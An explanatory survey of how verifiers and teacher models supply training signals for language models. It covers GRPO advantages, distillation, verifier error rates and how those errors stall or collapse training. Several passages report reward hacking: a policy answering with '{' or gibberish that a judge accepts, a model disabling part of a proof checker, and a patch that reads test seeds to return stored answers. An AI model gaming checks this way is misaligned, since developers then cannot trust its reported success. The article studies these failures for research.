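# Failure modes of verifier-based and teacher-based training signals for language models

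## How verifiers and teachers produce a training signal

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model to answer questions, follow instructions and work through problems. This requires a training signal, a number assigned to the model's output that determines which behaviour becomes more or less likely. People can supply it by rating answers, but this is slow and expensive, so much post-training now uses two automatic substitutes. One is a verifier, a procedure that scores an answer without human help, such as a program that compares a final number with an answer key, a suite of software tests, a proof checker, or a second language model acting as judge. The other is a teacher, usually a stronger model, whose token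 probabilities a student model learns to match.

Each signal is a proxy for something developers want but cannot compute directly, and the two can diverge. Most controlled experiments on how this happens use small open models, many from Alibaba's Qwen family, on mathematics and coding tasks. It is often unclear how well their results apply to the largest models.

One arithmetic prompt can illustrate both signals from start to finish. A ribbon is 2 metres long, and someone cuts off 1 1/2 metres. The question is how many metres remain. The answer key contains "1/2".

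### From a verdict to an update

In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and an update shifts the model towards the outputs that scored well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verifier provides the score. The policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one complete response sampled from it. Sampling is random, so the same prompt can yield different rollouts.

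The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training. For grade-school word problems like the ribbon, its verifier compared the last number in the response with the answer key and gave 10 points for a match and 0 otherwise. The full set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, describes this stage as a small run that people now see as a precursor of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

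DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that was trained with rule-based rewards alone. One reward was for correctness. Mathematics answers had to appear in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could check them, and code had to pass test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, was for putting the reasoning between the required tags. This training used no worked solutions, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

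A bare verdict leaves a question open: is a success on this prompt unusual for the policy, or routine? Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind *Tulu 3*, answers it by training a second network to estimate the reward to expect. DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without that network. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. Rollout i has reward rᵢ, and its advantage, the number that sets how strongly the update raises or lowers its probability, is

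Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division cancels the scale, so under GRPO it would make no difference whether a correct answer earned 10 points or 1.

Suppose the policy produces four rollouts for the ribbon problem. The table gives their advantages under an exact-match checker and under a lax checker that accepts any final answer containing the characters "1/2".

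| What the rollout does | Final answer | Exact-match reward | Advantage | Lax reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts correctly | 1/2 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Adds instead of subtracting | 3 1/2 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Ignores the fraction | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Reads 1 1/2 as 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

With exact matching, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each of the other three gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. All the tokens in a rollout share its advantage, so the update raises the probability of every token in the correct rollout, including any clumsy steps, and lowers the probability of every token in the others, including any sensible steps.

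GRPO limits the size of each update in two ways. It clips the ratio between a rollout's new and old probability, so that moving the ratio very far in a single step does not improve the objective further. It also penalizes the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the policy. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they separate. In *Tulu 3*, a weaker penalty let the model drift further, and more drift typically meant lower average scores across the whole set of evaluations. Training R1-Zero took 10,400 GRPO steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question.

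GRPO in its original form also has a length bias unrelated to verifier errors. It averages over the tokens of each rollout, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that GRPO has a bias that lengthens responses, especially wrong ones, and proposed a corrected variant, Dr. GRPO. This variant doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation, so the four ribbon rollouts would have advantages of +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25.

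If all four rollouts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the all-wrong group as a critical failure of RLVR. Such groups matter because developers most want a policy to learn from the problems it cannot yet solve. A policy that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail every attempt in 81% of groups of four and 44% of groups of sixteen.

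### When the verdict is wrong

In the right-hand half of the table, the lax checker accepts the rollout that added the lengths because its final answer, 3 1/2, contains "1/2". Both accepted rollouts get +1.00, so the update reinforces adding as strongly as subtracting. It also reinforces subtracting less than before, because a success counts for less when half the group is accepted than when only one rollout is. No later step of the algorithm can distinguish the two accepted rollouts. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

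This effect is stronger on hard prompts. When the verifier accepts a share s of the rollouts in a group, each accepted rollout gets an advantage of √((1 − s)/s), so rarer acceptances are reinforced more strongly. A single accepted rollout among sixteen gets √15, or about +3.87. If the policy cannot solve the problem, that acceptance must be an error, and the wrong answer receives all of the reinforcement.

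The accepted 3 1/2 is a false positive, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects. Exact string matching would reject 3 1/2, but it would also reject a rollout that correctly ends in "0.5", because the string differs from "1/2". The effect on training depends on the rest of the group. If "0.5" was the only correct answer, every rollout gets a reward of zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If another rollout wrote "1/2", then "0.5" gets a negative advantage, and the policy learns to prefer fractions to decimals as well as learning the arithmetic.

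The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted, and the false-negative rate the share of correct answers rejected. How large these rates are for real verifiers is a matter for measurement, but some of their effect follows from arithmetic alone. Say a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, purely by chance. A correct answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The difference, 0.7, is what remains of the original gap of 1 between right and wrong. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J:

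J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

Subtracting the group mean removes the 0.1 that every answer earns regardless, so on average the errors leave a weaker signal that still points the right way, as long as J is above zero. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the scale again.)

That calculation holds only for random errors, which depend only on whether the answer is correct. The lax ribbon checker makes systematic errors, which depend on a property of the prompt or response, in this case the characters "1/2". A policy can learn to produce those characters, but random errors give it no such pattern to learn. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

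The verifier reward is the average reward that the training verifier gives, and the oracle reward is the average that a perfect verifier would give to the same outputs. For the four ribbon rollouts under the lax checker, the verifier reward is 0.50 and the oracle reward is 0.25. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by means that do not achieve the intended task. It looks like progress on the training curve because the curve normally plots the verifier reward.

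The designer must also choose what the oracle counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. A ribbon rollout with two mistakes that cancel out would count as a success only if the oracle judges the final answer alone.

### From a teacher's probabilities to an update

The older way to learn from a teacher is imitation. The teacher writes solutions to many prompts, and the student trains to predict that text token by token. This is called off-policy distillation because the text comes from a model other than the one being trained. *KDRL* (2025) explains that making the teacher's text as likely as possible under the student amounts to minimising the forward KL divergence, KL(T ‖ S), where T and S are the teacher's and student's distributions over responses. A richer version also uses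 the teacher's text, but trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token at each position instead of predicting only the token the teacher wrote.

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a student on the teacher's prefixes and then having it predict from its own. A competent teacher's solutions to the ribbon problem all begin by subtracting, so none of them shows how to continue after "2 +". The student will sometimes write "2 +", and it must then extend a text unlike anything in its training. *KDRL* describes exposure bias as especially severe for reasoning models because their responses are so long. A rough calculation supports this. If a student has a one-in-a-thousand chance of straying from teacher-like text at each token, about 95% of its 50-token answers stay teacher-like throughout, compared with under 1% of its 5,000-token answers.

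On-policy distillation (OPD) removes the mismatch by changing who writes. The student produces the rollout. The teacher writes nothing; it processes the same prompt and the student's text so far, and computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. The signal for a token yₜ is the log-ratio

ℓₜ = log T(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt. A positive value means that the teacher gives the token more probability than the student does, and the update raises it. A negative value lowers it.

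In the ribbon problem, suppose the student has written "2" and the next token decides the operation. The student gives "−" a probability of 0.50 and "+" a probability of 0.40, while the teacher gives them 0.90 and 0.02. If the student samples "−", the log-ratio is ln(0.90/0.50) = +0.59. If it samples "+", the log-ratio is ln(0.02/0.40) = −3.00. So the rollout with "+", which the lax checker accepted, gets a large penalty at the token where it went wrong.

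Over a whole response, the quantity that OPD minimises is the reverse KL divergence,

KL(S ‖ T) = E[log S(y | x) − log T(y | x)], with y sampled from the student.

The reverse KL is the average amount by the which the student's log-probability for its own responses exceeds the teacher's. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The same formula applies at a single position. If all the remaining tokens in the example are treated as one token, with probability 0.10 under the student and 0.08 under the teacher, the log-ratio of teacher to student probability averages −0.93 over the student's choices, so the reverse KL at that position is 0.93.

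Forward KL is averaged over the teacher's text and reverse KL over the student's, and for a small student the difference is large. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued in *MiniLLM* that under forward KL, a student too small to copy everything its teacher can write will spread its probability too widely, including onto text the teacher would almost never produce. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the teacher's main ways of answering and leave out the rest. They tested this on instruction-following with students of 120 million to 7 billion parameters. On one held-out set, with GPT-4 grading responses against reference answers, their 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student scored 76.4, compared with 73.6 for the same model trained on teacher-written text and 79.0 for the 13-billion-parameter teacher.

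Gu and colleagues also showed that the gradient of reverse KL has the form of a reinforcement learning update, with log-ratios in place of rewards. In their version, the update for each token uses its own log-ratio and those of all the tokens after it. Many later implementations use only the token's own log-ratio. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) shows that this shortcut gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the divergence at that position, but in general a biased one for the whole response, because it leaves out the token's effect on the text that follows.

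The other starting point of OPD is *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), which introduced a method called GKD. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) credits it with extending on-policy training to divergences other than reverse KL. The teacher is usually larger than the student, but in one of the GKD paper's experiments both were FLAN-T5 Large, and only the teacher had trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The teacher solved 20.5% of the test problems, and the student initially solved 14.4%. After distillation, the student outperformed the teacher, and training on the student's own outputs worked better than training on fixed text.

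OPD has since been used in production. By mid-2026, Zhang could cite technical reports for Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 that describe some form of it. Its uses in these reports include transferring ability from a large model to a small one, merging several specialist teachers into one student, and keeping later stages of training from undoing earlier ones.

### What each signal measures

A verdict is a sparse signal because the policy may write thousands of tokens and receive only a single 0 or 1 at the end, with no indication of which step earned it. A log-ratio provides a dense signal of one number per token. It also needs no comparison group, so the policy can learn from a single rollout. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student that, for a fixed amount of computation, one rollout on each of many prompts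 beat eight rollouts on each of fewer prompts. GRPO cannot learn from one rollout per prompt because the advantage in a group of one is always zero.

The verdict at least gives a bounded signal. In a group of four with rewards of 0 and 1, no advantage can exceed 1.73 in either direction. A log-ratio has no limit, so if the teacher had given "+" a probability of one in a million, the value at that token would have been −12.9, enough for one position to outweigh dozens of ordinary ones.

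A log-ratio also doesn't measure correctness. Once the ribbon rollout has written "2 +", the rest of it, "1 1/2 = 3 1/2", is sound arithmetic, and a teacher continuing from that prefix may well give those tokens high probability. In that case, only one token is penalized even though the final answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues describe the token-level signal as unconstrained, highly variable and decoupled from the accuracy of the response, whereas they call outcome rewards strictly tied to final correctness. That contrast overstates the reliability of verifiers, because an outcome reward is tied to the checker's verdict, which matches correctness only as far as the checker is right. A teacher can also be highly accurate on its own text and still give poor guidance on a particular student's text.

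A more basic weakness of both methods is that they optimise what is scored. RLVR makes a policy more likely to write whatever the verifier accepts, OPD makes a student more likely to write whatever its teacher assigns high probability, and neither process has any other information about what the developers intended. Guo and colleagues kept learned reward models away from R1's reasoning tasks because they had observed that such models invite reward hacking in large training runs. They used rules instead, which are harder to game but can still be gamed, as the lax ribbon checker shows. The same problem appeared with teachers as early as *MiniLLM*, where Gu and colleagues found that students, especially small ones, sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly. To counter this, they had the teacher help write the rollouts by mixing its probabilities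 into the student's at a weight of 20% during sampling.

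## What verifiers get wrong, and how often

A verifier has several parts, and each can fail separately. Gupta and Joshi trace errors to four places: the reference answer, the extraction of the model's answer, the comparison of the two, and any access the policy has to the environment where the checking happens.

The reference answer can be wrong. If the answer key for the ribbon problem contained "3 1/2", a flawless comparison would reward every rollout that added the lengths and reject every rollout that subtracted them correctly. Gupta and Joshi cite Liu and colleagues (2023), who found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

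A verifier can reject a correct answer because it extracts the wrong part of the response. Under the last-number rule in *Tulu 3*, the verifier would extract 50 from a rollout ending "1/2 metre, which is 50 centimetres" and give no reward if the reference answer was in metres.

The check itself can also introduce systematic errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) examined a checker that accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upward, because 1 is exactly 0.01% of 10,000.

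A policy with access to the verifier can change the check instead of finding an output that wrongly passes it. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, describes a proof-writing task in which an attacking model defined a custom command that switched off part of the proof checker, which then accepted the proof.

### Answer checkers mostly reject

Most audits report precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts). The false-negative rate is one minus recall.

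Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct after confirming on 1,000 examples that these closely matched two people's verdicts. Precision on mathematics was at least 0.99. The table gives recall on four mathematics training sets and on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers general science.

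| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

On average, the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. In one typical error, a checker rejected 45° because the answer key had π/4.

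Xin measured false negatives without anyone having to judge correctness. Starting from 4,990 reference answers, Xin applied rewrites that cannot change the meaning, so any rejection is a mistake. Four checker configurations accepted 95.2%, 87.3%, 79.9% and 53.8% of the rewrites. The two lowest figures came from Math-Verify under two different settings, which disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. With the default settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. For example, adding a full stop after "1/2" in mathematical typesetting code turned an acceptance into a rejection. The configuration that accepted 87.3% of the rewrites never rejected any. It failed to parse the other 12.7% and returned no verdict on them.

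These percentages show how fragile the checkers are, but they don't predict error rates in training, because models don't produce Xin's rewrites in equal proportions. The recall figures from Huang and colleagues are a better guide because they come from real model outputs.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. This much-quoted figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the share of correct answers that were rejected. The model wrote four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, so the 87,000 mistaken rejections were less than 9% of all its responses. The most common cause was ordinary language in the response or the answer key.

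A checker that compares answers with a single reference answer tends to err by rejecting correct ones, because a correct answer can be written in many forms and a programmer has to anticipate each of them. It accepts a wrong answer only if one of its rules happens to treat that answer as equivalent to the reference.

### Tests mostly accept, and proofs depend on the statement

A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so it misses errors that appear only on other inputs. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured this effect on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, using MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 tests per task. Of the programs from a small Qwen model that passed the original tests, 15.30% failed the extra ones.

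Failing the extra tests does not prove that a program is wrong, however, because an audit that scores one checker with another is subject to the second checker's errors. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that were rewarded under the original tests during training but failed the extra ones, and could confirm only 47.57% as wrong code. Many of the others failed because of faulty extra tests, inputs outside the task's specification or time limits.

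For larger software tasks, Rajan asked Claude models to write patches that pass a task's tests without fixing the bug, then ran each passing patch alongside the reference fix. On 49 real bug reports from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a passing patch that behaved differently from the fix for 22.4% of tasks. With the stronger Sonnet 5.5, the rate was 57.8%, or 32.0% when the prompt did not include part of the reference fix. The tests were the same each time, so the rate depends on the attacking model as much as on the tests. Without the comparison to the reference fix, Sonnet 4's rate would have been 28.6%, because on three tasks its only passing patches were the correct fix.

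Those figures count tasks where a deliberate search succeeds, and errors in ordinary work are rarer. Rajan also examined 873 patches from a coding model's training data that had passed their tests and were worded differently from the reference fix. Model reviewers judged 6.9% of them wrong. One patch detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table.

Verifiers also reject correct patches, and an audit that looks only for accepted wrong ones misses these errors. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least 59.4% of which had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test writer who misunderstands a task adds requirements that the task does not have. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed the reference fix, for reasons such as a wrong import path or an assertion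 that reversed the documented behaviour.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) gives an example of the resulting trade. On one problem, generated tests cut the false-positive rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but acceptance of correct solutions fell from 100% to 80.52%. Youden's J barely moves, from 0.80 to 0.78. (Manual inspection suggested that the original tests had missed many subtleties, so some of the newly rejected solutions may have deserved it.)

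A formal proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement is a correct translation of the original problem. Division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, so a careless translation of the ribbon problem into natural numbers makes 1/2 equal to 0, and Lean will accept a proof that 1 metre of ribbon remains. Gupta and Joshi cite Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman's (2026) audit of five Lean benchmarks, which reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were vacuous, so proving them establishes nothing, while others were unprovable, so a policy that solves the intended problem still earns no reward.

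### Judging models mostly accept

Developers use a judging model when rules reject too many correct answers, because a judge can treat 45° and π/4 as the same angle. How much this helps depends on the type of answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that training with a judge instead of rules made little difference when most answers were numbers, but a large difference when most were complex mathematical objects.

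The flexibility also brings false positives. In examples from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a strict script rejected the correct answer f(x) = 2x because the model had put it in a box, while OpenAI's o3, acting as judge, gave credit for sets that were only partly correct. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language-model judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Youden's J was therefore 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge.

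Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao and colleagues, as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, found that single symbols and stock openings produced average false-positive rates of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o, both models from 2024. A second automatic grader may miss the same errors as the first. *Toward Unified Evaluation of Mathematical AI* compared judges with process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, on 150 proofs sampled from a collection. Both were too lenient in 48% of disagreements.

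Some reward models reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) estimated the error rates of existing reward models before training with them. For one of these, AceMath-7B-RM, Gupta and Joshi report a false-positive rate of 2.0% and a false-negative rate of 39.2%. The wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to reject than a policy's own mistakes. A reward model outputs a score, so the balance between the two kinds of error also depends on the cutoff chosen for accepting an answer.

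### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues then used their verifiers as rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems. Math-Verify checked each answer first, and a judging model checked only the answers that Math-Verify rejected. With an off-the-shelf judge of 1.5 billion parameters, the best checkpoint averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for rules alone.

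They then tried to improve the judge by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own assessments that agreed with GPT-4o. In offline tests on answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the judge's precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. In training, however, the verifier reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, while the oracle reward, again from GPT-4o, eventually fell steeply. The best checkpoint averaged only 55.6, and accuracy later collapsed. When training used only rules, the two rewards stayed close.

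The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long string of random characters. In one case, the judge accepted "{" when the correct answer was 0.3. Its written reasoning was that the bracket represented the set containing 0.3, and that this set was equivalent to the number.

The same judge did worse than rules on two other datasets. Training on Skywork-OR1 led to an average score of 55.5 with the judge and 58.7 with rules. After training on general science with the judge, the policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, slightly below its 36.4% before training. The policy trained with rules scored 41.4%, even though Math-Verify rejects more than half of the correct answers in that training set.

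Fine-tuning a judge does not always lead to hacking. Another fine-tuned judge, general-verifier, was more accurate offline, and training with it showed no sign of hacking. Neither did training with xVerify, which gives a verdict without reasoning first. Huang and colleagues also tested the judges on 13 kinds of junk answer. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify accepted 0.4% of these answers on average, the off-the-shelf judge 12.3% and the hacked judge 18.8%.

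That ordering is only a partial explanation. The off-the-shelf judge accepted gibberish about twice as often as the hacked one (20.8% against 10.6%), yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that their policy was too weak to find the exploit. Luck may also have played a part, since a policy can only reinforce a trigger it happens to sample.

### When the policy changes

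The offline test did not reveal this failure because its answers came from a model trying to solve the problems, so a judge's treatment of "{" hardly affected the judge's score. During training, the policy's answers shift towards whatever the judge accepts.

Even if a checker's error rates are constant, its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 4% of wrong ones. If the policy is right 80% of the time, 99% of the accepted answers are correct. If the policy is right 10% of the time, only 71% are. A precision of 99% measured on a strong model is therefore weak evidence that the checker will be as precise on a weaker one.

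A verifier's error rates can also depend on which model writes the answers. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify's recall was lower on answers from stronger reasoning models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match. Gupta and Joshi report a larger shift for judges without a reference answer. The share of wrong answers that the judge rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the answering model got stronger. Both studies compared different models, though, and did not follow one policy through training.

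Fewer studies have measured errors on the policy's own outputs. One such measure is the gap between verifier reward and oracle reward, which equals the share of responses wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected. In the general-science run of Huang and colleagues, this gap reached about 0.2. If the oracle, GPT-4o, was right, the verifier was by then wrongly accepting at least about a fifth of responses.

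Xu and colleagues checked a rule-based verifier's verdicts throughout training and found that false negatives made up about 20% of rollouts on average. By the end, about half of the prompts had produced at least one false negative. They take the rise in this cumulative share as a sign that the policy was exploring new answer formats, but it would also have risen under a constant error rate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with real unit tests during training. A 4-billion-parameter judge had lower precision and slightly higher recall than a 30-billion-parameter one. Each judge assessed a different policy's outputs, so the comparison cannot separate the quality of the judge from the difficulty of the outputs.

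Zhang found a counterexample to drift. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests showed no detectable trend over 400 training steps. It was 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. An audit before training had largely predicted which tasks these programs would come from (a rank correlation of 0.80). The policy was small and the tasks were short, so a stronger policy might still find more such programs. For verifiers that have a reference answer or test suite, Gupta and Joshi consider drift a hypothesis, and they recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

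## How verifier errors delay, stall or destroy learning

How much a verifier's errors harm training depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to cause them. It cannot learn to cause random errors, and a short calculation predicts much of their effect.

### Random errors weaken the signal

If a is the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate, the expected reward under random errors is

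E[r] = a + (1 − a − b)c = a + Jc

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the group mean removes a and leaves the clean signal scaled by Youden's J, which is 0.7 in the earlier example with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors also change. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the combined effect. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the verifier accepts a share q = a + Jp of its rollouts. In a large group, the average advantage of correct rollouts exceeds that of wrong ones by

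J / √(q(1 − q))

The errors above shrink this gap from 2.00 to 1.41 (about 30%) on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, from 3.33 to 1.86 (44%) on a prompt it solves one time in ten, and from 3.33 to 1.58 (53%) on a prompt it solves nine times in ten. They therefore shrink the gap least on prompts of medium difficulty.

Rad and colleagues modeled how this gap, J, affects training in a simplified setting where a policy chooses among a few recurring ways of answering. The share of wrong answers shrinks if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and grows if J is negative. As long as J is positive, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. With J = 0.5, it needs roughly twice as many steps as with an error-free verifier.

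To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. The model solved 12.8% of held-out problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
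| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J had the predicted effect, and training with a verifier only slightly worse than chance wiped out almost all of the model's ability. The claim about where training ends up is harder to judge, because every noisy run was still behind the clean one when training stopped, and the experiment can't show whether they would have caught up.

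The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because the gap depends on q as well as on J. On a prompt the policy solves one time in ten, the gap in a large group is 1.76 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone. (In groups of eight, the size used here, the difference is smaller but in the same direction.) On a prompt it solves nine times in ten, the two figures swap. So false positives should do more damage when problems are hard for the policy, as these were, and false negatives when they are easy. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues that fits this pattern, in which false negatives did more damage on the grade-school problems of GSM8K.

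A KL penalty changes the prediction because training then settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference model. A lower J moves that point closer to the reference model, and more training steps do not recover the difference.

### How much random noise models tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* that training can tolerate many verifier errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO with no KL penalty, and inverted the verdict on every rollout for a random share of the questions. With 40% of questions inverted, which makes J equal to 0.2, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% inverted, which makes J zero, training failed.

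Most of that rise did not require a correctness signal. When Lv and colleagues rewarded the policy only for using stock phrases such as "we know that", accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, before the model's reasoning grew long enough to exceed the length limit. They conclude that rollouts with wrong answers often contain reasoning worth reinforcing. Another reading is that if rewarding stock phrases alone can raise accuracy to 70% on a benchmark, that benchmark is poorly suited to measuring how much wrong verdicts harm learning.

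Other models tolerated less error. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with 30% of questions inverted, although the theory predicts only slower learning at the resulting J of 0.4. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) links tolerance to the match between model and task. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B kept reasonable scores under rewards unrelated to correctness, while Llama-3.1-8B did not improve. Neither model made meaningful gains from such rewards on hard logic puzzles.

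The effect of verifier errors also depends on how they are grouped. According to Gupta and Joshi, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* found that inverting up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while inverting 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Judged by J alone, the group errors should have done more harm, since J is 0.7 when 15% of groups are inverted and 0.8 when 10% of individual verdicts are. The reason may lie in groups where every rollout fails. Inverting the whole group gives every rollout the same reward, so the group still contributes nothing to the update, but inverting one verdict gives all of the reinforcement to a single wrong answer. Lv and colleagues had instead assumed that errors on individual rollouts would only slow convergence.

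El Mansouri and colleagues found the largest losses from random flips, with drops of between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of epochs with a KL penalty and without GRPO's usual clipping. In a short test, restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points, so the training setup explains part of the damage. Noise can also harm abilities that training didn't target. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Cai and colleagues, uncorrected noise cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

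### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added known kinds of errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimals per problem, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four rollouts per problem. Because a program can compute every true answer, they could also record the oracle reward (the reward without the added errors) throughout training.

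They describe three ways a faulty checker can change the course of training. In a delay, the oracle reward lags behind that of the clean run but ends close to it. In a plateau, it rises and then stops well short. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes almost to zero. The table gives the percentage of single sampled answers to 500 new problems that were correct.

| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
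|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
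| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |

Egashira and colleagues classify random verifier errors as delaying learning. That fits Qwen, but OLMo did not catch up within the training budget. It finished 13.5 points below its clean run when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

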